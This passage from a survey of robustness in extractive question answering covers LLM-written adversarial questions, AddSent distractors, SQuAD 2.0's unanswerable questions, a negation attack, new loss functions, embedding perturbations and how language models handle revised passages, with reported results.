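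### Adversarial questions from large language models

Newer methods have a large language model write the questions and use a weaker model's mistakes to improve them. *Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (Grari, Tomoiagă and colleagues, 2026) applies this to legal contracts. A strong model and a weak one answer the same question about a contract. The strong model compares the two answers, describes where the weak model's answer falls short, and rewrites the question to make the answers differ more. After several rounds, the weak model trains on the final questions with the strong model's answers.

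They tested the eight-billion-parameter model LLaMA3-8b on 491 questions about three contracts:

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 69.5% |
| Challenging questions, not adapted to the weak model | 147,000 | 75.8% |
| Adversarial questions | 96,000 | 82.7% |

This is a fairer test of adversarial writing than the 2021 experiment, because a strong language model also wrote the questions in the second row and the only major difference is the repeated rewriting. Accuracy also rose with more rounds of rewriting. But the generated questions were about the same contracts as the test questions, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy would improve on other documents, or whether LLaMA forgot anything. Also, when two models disagree on a question, the strong model may be the one that got it wrong.

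With little data, a language model can also write variants of existing examples. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, use such variants in a training objective that minimises the worst loss within each group:

minimise the average over examples of [ max over variants of loss(variant) ]

This gets more use out of each original example, and the reported benefits are clearest when training data is scarce. However, the variant with the highest loss may be one that accidentally changes the right answer.

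Several recent systems avoid questions that are too hard. In *SPICE* (2025), a language model in one role writes questions from a document, and in another role answers them without seeing it. The writer's reward drops steeply for questions that are too easy or too hard. *WIST* (2026) has a similar set-up, in which the model answers each question several times. If the probability of a correct answer is p, the variance of the results is

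p(1 − p)

which is highest when the model is right half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. WIST skips a document if all its valid questions have zero variance in the sampled answers. This is close to Chen and Tanrikulu's measure of ambiguity, with repeated attempts in place of repeated epochs. AdversarialQA's collection rule, by contrast, kept any question that defeated the model once.

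Medium difficulty doesn't guarantee a good question either. *CasePlay* (2026), which generates medical questions from case reports, adds a separate reward for quality. In all three systems, the model answers without seeing the document, so this training develops recall and reasoning more than finding an answer in a passage.

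## Alternatives to adding adversarial questions

Researchers have also tried to make models robust by training them to recognise questions with no answer, changing the loss function, perturbing the word vectors during training, or using a much larger model. For comparison, training on varied distractors raised the AddSent F1 of Liu, Liu and colleagues' BERT-base model by about 30 points while barely lowering its SQuAD score. None of the first three alternatives has raised scores on AddSent-style distractors that much, but perturbing the word vectors also improves accuracy on standard questions.

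### Unanswerable questions

SQuAD 2.0 keeps the questions from version 1.1 and adds others that the passage doesn't answer. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, put its training set at about 130,000 questions, a third of them unanswerable. Tran and Kretchmar (2024), in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models*, explain that workers wrote each unanswerable question to resemble an answerable one, after seeing the passage, the answerable question and its answer. For example, one passage lists two deserts to the east of a region and the Mexican border to the south. The unanswerable question is "What desert is to the south near Arizona?", and a model that only matches words will name one of the deserts.

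An AddSent distractor also looks relevant without answering the question, so training on SQuAD 2.0 might help against distractors. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* reports a test of this idea on the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a relative of BERT whose pretraining hides whole phrases. A program added one AddSent-style sentence to each passage. The table gives the average F1 of the three models on answerable questions only.

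| Training data | No distractor | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 90.5 | 67.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0, model may reply "unanswerable" | 83.0 | 57.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, model must choose a span | 90.4 | 73.5 |

Training on unanswerable questions seemed to make the models worse, but it also changed the kind of error they made. The distractor changed a correct answer into a wrong span on only 8–11% of questions for the models trained on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 25–29% for those trained on SQuAD 1.1. On another 15–21% of questions, it changed the SQuAD 2.0 models' correct answer into "unanswerable". Both kinds of error lower F1, although a user may prefer no answer to a false one.

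When the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 had to choose a span, they scored about six points higher with a distractor than the models trained on SQuAD 1.1. Requiring a span works only if every question is known to have an answer, and then there is little need for a model that can decline to answer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of unanswerable questions, because SQuAD 2.0 has about 40,000 more training questions than version 1.1.

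The benefit carried over to most of the five unfamiliar datasets in the study. The models again had to choose a span.

| Test data (average F1) | SQuAD 1.1, no distractor | SQuAD 2.0, no distractor | SQuAD 1.1, distractor | SQuAD 2.0, distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.6 | 59.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| HotpotQA | 65.1 | 58.6 | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2 | 62.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
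| SearchQA | 27.1 | 30.3 | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| NewsQA | 57.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 49.6 |

The poor result on HotpotQA came from SpanBERT, whose score without distractors was 14 points lower after training on SQuAD 2.0. BERT and RoBERTa both did better on attacked HotpotQA questions after the same training. On SearchQA, most of the advantage of training on SQuAD 2.0 appeared even without a distractor, so it has little to do with resisting attacks.

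### An attack that exploits unanswerable questions

The same study introduced a negation attack to find out why the models often replied "unanswerable". A program puts "not" before the first adjective in the question, then combines the result with a fake answer to make a sentence that is added to the passage. One question asks which choice people typically leave independent when they want to stay abstract, and the added sentence ends "base64 choice is typically left not independent." A human reader can ignore this sentence because it clearly doesn't answer the question and the rest of the passage is unchanged.

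The three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 could reply "unanswerable", and their average F1 fell from 83.4 to 24.6. On 38–45% of the questions, they switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable". They seem to have learned to find the sentence most like the question and to give no answer if that sentence contradicts it. This shortcut works on SQuAD 2.0, where an unanswerable question usually resembles one sentence of the passage but conflicts with it. The shortcut fails when another sentence contains the answer.

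The damage depends on how the unanswerable questions were produced. Tran and Kretchmar also trained models on SQuAD AGent, which has the same answerable questions as SQuAD 2.0. Its unanswerable questions are existing questions paired with passages that don't contain the answer, so nobody wrote them to look answerable. After ordinary training, models trained on AGent scored 65.5 with AddSent-style distractors and 42.8 under the negation attack, compared with 55.4 and 29.7 for models trained on SQuAD 2.0. However, the AGent models recognised only 27.4% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, compared with 76.1% for the SQuAD 2.0 models.

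### Changing the loss

Tran and Kretchmar blame two features of ordinary training for these failures. The loss treats an unanswerable question as if its answer were a special marker at the start of the input, and every training question has at most one answer.

Their new loss has two parts. The first is the usual softmax loss, except that for an unanswerable question all n positions in the input have the same target probability, 1/n. This can't be enough alone, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. The second part therefore treats each position as a separate yes-or-no decision:

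Tagging loss = −Σₖ [ yₖ log σ(sₖ) + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − σ(sₖ)) ]

Here sₖ is the start score of position k, σ converts it into a probability, and yₖ is 1 if an answer starts there and 0 otherwise. The end scores have a matching term. The total loss is twice the first part plus the second. The model gives no answer if its best span has a combined start and end score below zero.

The two parts could conflict on unanswerable questions, since one pushes the scores towards equality and the other pushes them down. The gradient for a start score shows which is stronger:

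σ(sₖ) + 2(pₖ − 1/n)

where pₖ is the softmax probability of position k. If sₖ is zero or higher, the first term is at least 0.5. With 384 positions, the second term is always above −2/384, or about −0.005. The gradient is therefore positive, and training lowers the score.

### Giving some questions two answers

Tran and Kretchmar also gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second, synthetic answer:

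1. They paired each question with ten other passages, and ten trained models looked for an answer in each.
2. They took the answer the models chose most often, provided it had little overlap with the real one.
3. A language model turned the question and this answer into a statement, and a program inserted it at a random place in the original passage.

In one example, the question is which General Assembly resolution made genocide a prosecutable act in 1948. The passage names the Genocide Convention, and the inserted sentence reads "In 1948, Resolution 46/3 established genocide as a prosecutable act." This is false but answers the question, so training counts both the Genocide Convention and Resolution 46/3 as correct. The table gives average F1 for BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT after training on SQuAD 2.0.

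| Test data | Ordinary training | New loss only | New loss and synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 76.1 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| AGent, unanswerable | 47.3 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Answerable, with AddSent-style distractor | 55.4 | 52.5 | 68.5 |
| Answerable, with negation attack | 29.7 | 26.3 | 62.0 |

The full method raised overall F1 from 65.5 to 71.2 across the unattacked versions of SQuAD 2.0, AGent and a third dataset, ACE-whQA. The gain came entirely from unanswerable questions, where average F1 rose from 56.1 to 69.9, but average F1 on answerable questions fell from 74.9 to 72.4.

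The average drop under attack shrank from 40.7 points to 13.2. Nearly five points of that improvement come from the lower starting score on answerable questions, but scores under both attacks still rose substantially. This rise came from the synthetic answers, which made the models resist distractors. With the new loss alone, the average drop was 41.3 points (middle column), slightly larger than with ordinary training, although the loss did help models recognise unanswerable questions.

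In an experiment on SQuAD 1.1, using the synthetic answers without the tagging loss raised F1 with an AddSent-style distractor from 66.7 to 73.8 and lowered F1 on standard questions by only 0.2. The improvement justifies the small loss, but it is much smaller than the gains from training on distractors.

This method is also similar to adversarial training, since both insert sentences resembling the question into training passages. But here the model learns that a second plausible answer elsewhere doesn't make the first one wrong, rather than learning to reject the inserted sentence. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by putting ordinary distractors in the same 20% of passages and comparing the results.

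Losses can also target particular distractors. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh tried one that compares the correct name or date with up to five others of the same type in the passage:

Contrastive loss = −log [ exp(S₀) / (exp(S₀) + Σᵢ exp(Sᵢ)) ]

S₀ is the combined start and end score of the correct answer, and each Sᵢ is the score of a wrong alternative. They gave this loss and the ordinary one equal weight and trained ELECTRA-base on the 80-20 mix. Compared with ordinary training on that mix, EM rose by 1.5 points on AddSent (about 26 questions) and 0.8 on SQuAD. Even these small gains may not be due to the new loss, because the same run added about 2,100 training examples, including some with swapped names, and gave extra weight to examples with many names. The possible overlap between training and test questions affects this result too.

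### Disturbing the word vectors

Another method, which Lee's student project also used, leaves the training text unchanged and slightly alters the vectors that represent its words. Yang and colleagues' 2019 version adds the loss on the altered vectors to the ordinary loss:

Total loss = loss(x) + loss(x + εg/‖g‖)

Here x stands for the word vectors, and the term added to it is the same small step Lee used, in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

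The model Yang and colleagues tested on AddSent also used virtual adversarial training. This method finds the small change that most alters the model's predicted probabilities, then trains the model to keep them stable under that change. It needs no correct answers, so they could use the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 as unlabelled text.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, later adapted the method to question answering. In the standard version, each occurrence of a word gets its own change. In theirs, every "rock" in the passages of a training batch shifts in the same way, and every "rock" in the questions shifts in another. The input vector of a word w is

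v(w) + P(w) in the passage, and v(w) + Q(w) in the question

where v(w) is its usual vector and P and Q hold the shifts. Training adjusts both to increase the loss and discards them at the end, so the finished model is no larger or slower. The table gives F1 from both papers.

| Model and training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, ordinary | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| BERT-large, perturbed (both 2019 methods) | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
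| RoBERTa-base, ordinary | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, perturbed | 92.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, separate shifts | 92.3 | 64.7 | 73.6 |

Accuracy on standard questions rose every time, which rarely happens when researchers add distractors. BERT-base, not shown in the table, gained 1.5 points on SQuAD. But the gains on AddSent were only 2.5 to 5 points, and all the models still scored more than 27 points lower on AddSent than on SQuAD.

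Yang and colleagues concluded in 2019 that BERT had become better at reading in general but had gained little protection specific to adversarial examples. By their calculation, the perturbations closed 13.2% of the gap between the original score and 100 on SQuAD, but only 6.4% on AddSent. The same calculation suggests slightly more specific protection from the later method, separate shifts, which closed about 9% of the gap on SQuAD and 12% on AddSent. Separate shifts may help by making word matches between the question and passage less reliable, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

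The general improvement may come partly from rare words, whose vectors get little training. On SQuAD 2.0, perturbations raised F1 by 2.2 points on the examples with the most rare words and by 0.9 points on those with the fewest.

Unsurprisingly, this method does little against distractors. It trains a model to give the same answer when its input changes slightly, but AddSent exploits overstability, a model's failure to notice changes that matter.

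### How free-form answers change the scores

Large language models usually write an answer instead of marking a span, which makes EM and F1 harder to interpret. If the reference is "Denver Broncos" and a model writes "The Denver Broncos won Super Bowl 50," the answer is correct but gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.5, because four of its six scored words are not in the reference.

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, therefore used inclusion match for chat-style models. This measure, taken from Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler's *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), counts a response as correct if it contains any of the reference answers. In a manual check of 468 responses, 99.8% of its "correct" verdicts and 95.1% of its "wrong" verdicts were right. It could still overstate accuracy in a test with distractors, since a response that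 names both the real and fake answers would count as correct.

Free-form wording doesn't explain every gap between EM and F1. In *FoQA* (2025), a dataset of Faroese questions whose answers all appear in the text, GPT-4o had an F1 of 77.1 and an EM of 54.1, which is 70% of its F1. The three span-marking models in the same test had EMs between 69% and 74% of their F1s, so they had similar trouble with the exact boundaries of answers.

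Small span-marking models can also score higher than larger language models on word overlap after both are fine-tuned. *Improving Answer Extraction in Context-based Question Answering Systems Using LLMs* (2026) compares models on questions about a given text, using ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap. Fine-tuning raised the score of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters from 55.5 to 64.9, and that of RoBERTa-base from 3.3 to 86.8. The difference after fine-tuning was smaller on BERTScore, which compares meanings, with Qwen2.5 at 85.9 and RoBERTa-base at 95.4. These scores don't measure robustness, but they show why a language model's F1 shouldn't be compared directly with the scores of BERT or RoBERTa.

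### Do large language models have the same weakness?

Wu and colleagues replaced passages from SQuAD and other datasets with later Wikipedia revisions that still contained the reference answers, then tested language models on them. They selected 234 SQuAD 1.1 questions on which the revisions had caused trouble for BERT, RoBERTa and similar models. The table gives inclusion match.

| Model, without fine-tuning | Original passage | Revised passage | Relative change |
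|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 85.9 | −7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.0 | 81.2 | −7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.3 | 81.6 | −11.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 73.9 | −15.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 82.1 | 68.4 | −16.7% |

All the language models lost accuracy, even though the questions weren't chosen to defeat them. The larger Qwen model lost more than the smaller one. However, these revisions are unusually difficult. On the full set of revised SQuAD passages, no span-marking model lost more than about 3% of its F1.

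This is also a different weakness from the one AddSent exploits. In a sample of SQuAD 2.0 questions, editors left the sentence containing the answer unchanged in only 34.5% of the cases where a revision made a span-marking model fail, compared with 71.5% of the cases where every model still succeeded. The models were probably reacting to new wording around the same answer, whereas AddSent leaves that wording unchanged and adds a competing sentence.

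Putting examples of revised passages in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model rarely helped. Wu and colleagues gave twelve language models two pairs of original and revised examples, and only Mistral-7B (73.1 to 77.8) and Llama-3.1-8B (73.9 to 74.8) scored higher on the revised passages. OLMo-7B did worse on both the original passages (90.2 to 76.5) and the revised ones (82.9 to 76.1). Its relative drop between the two shrank from 8.1% to 0.6% only because its score on the originals fell more.

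An earlier version of *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) reports that revised AdversarialQA passages lowered the scores of thirteen language models by an average of 11.0% on the BiDAF set, 12.7% on the BERT set and 11.1% on the RoBERTa set. These are relative changes, so they don't show how many questions the models could answer before the revisions. The figures also need caution because the 2026 version leaves out AdversarialQA and reports much smaller changes for another dataset. On DROP, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 21.6% in the earlier version and 7.1% in the later one.

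*Lost in the Noise* provides more direct evidence on distractors. Reinforcement learning helped Qwen3-4B handle misleading passages, but ordinary fine-tuning did not. The passages are longer and more varied than AddSent's single sentences, but they test the same ability to ignore text that only looks relevant.

These results show that some language models still have trouble with altered or misleading text. But the models in Wu and colleagues' table date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results how often a leading model of late 2026 would choose an AddSent distractor. Even a high AddSent score would be hard to interpret, because SQuAD has been public since 2016. A language model may have seen the questions and correct answers in pretraining and could answer from memory despite the distractor. A fair test would need newly written passages and questions, each tested with and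 without a distractor.
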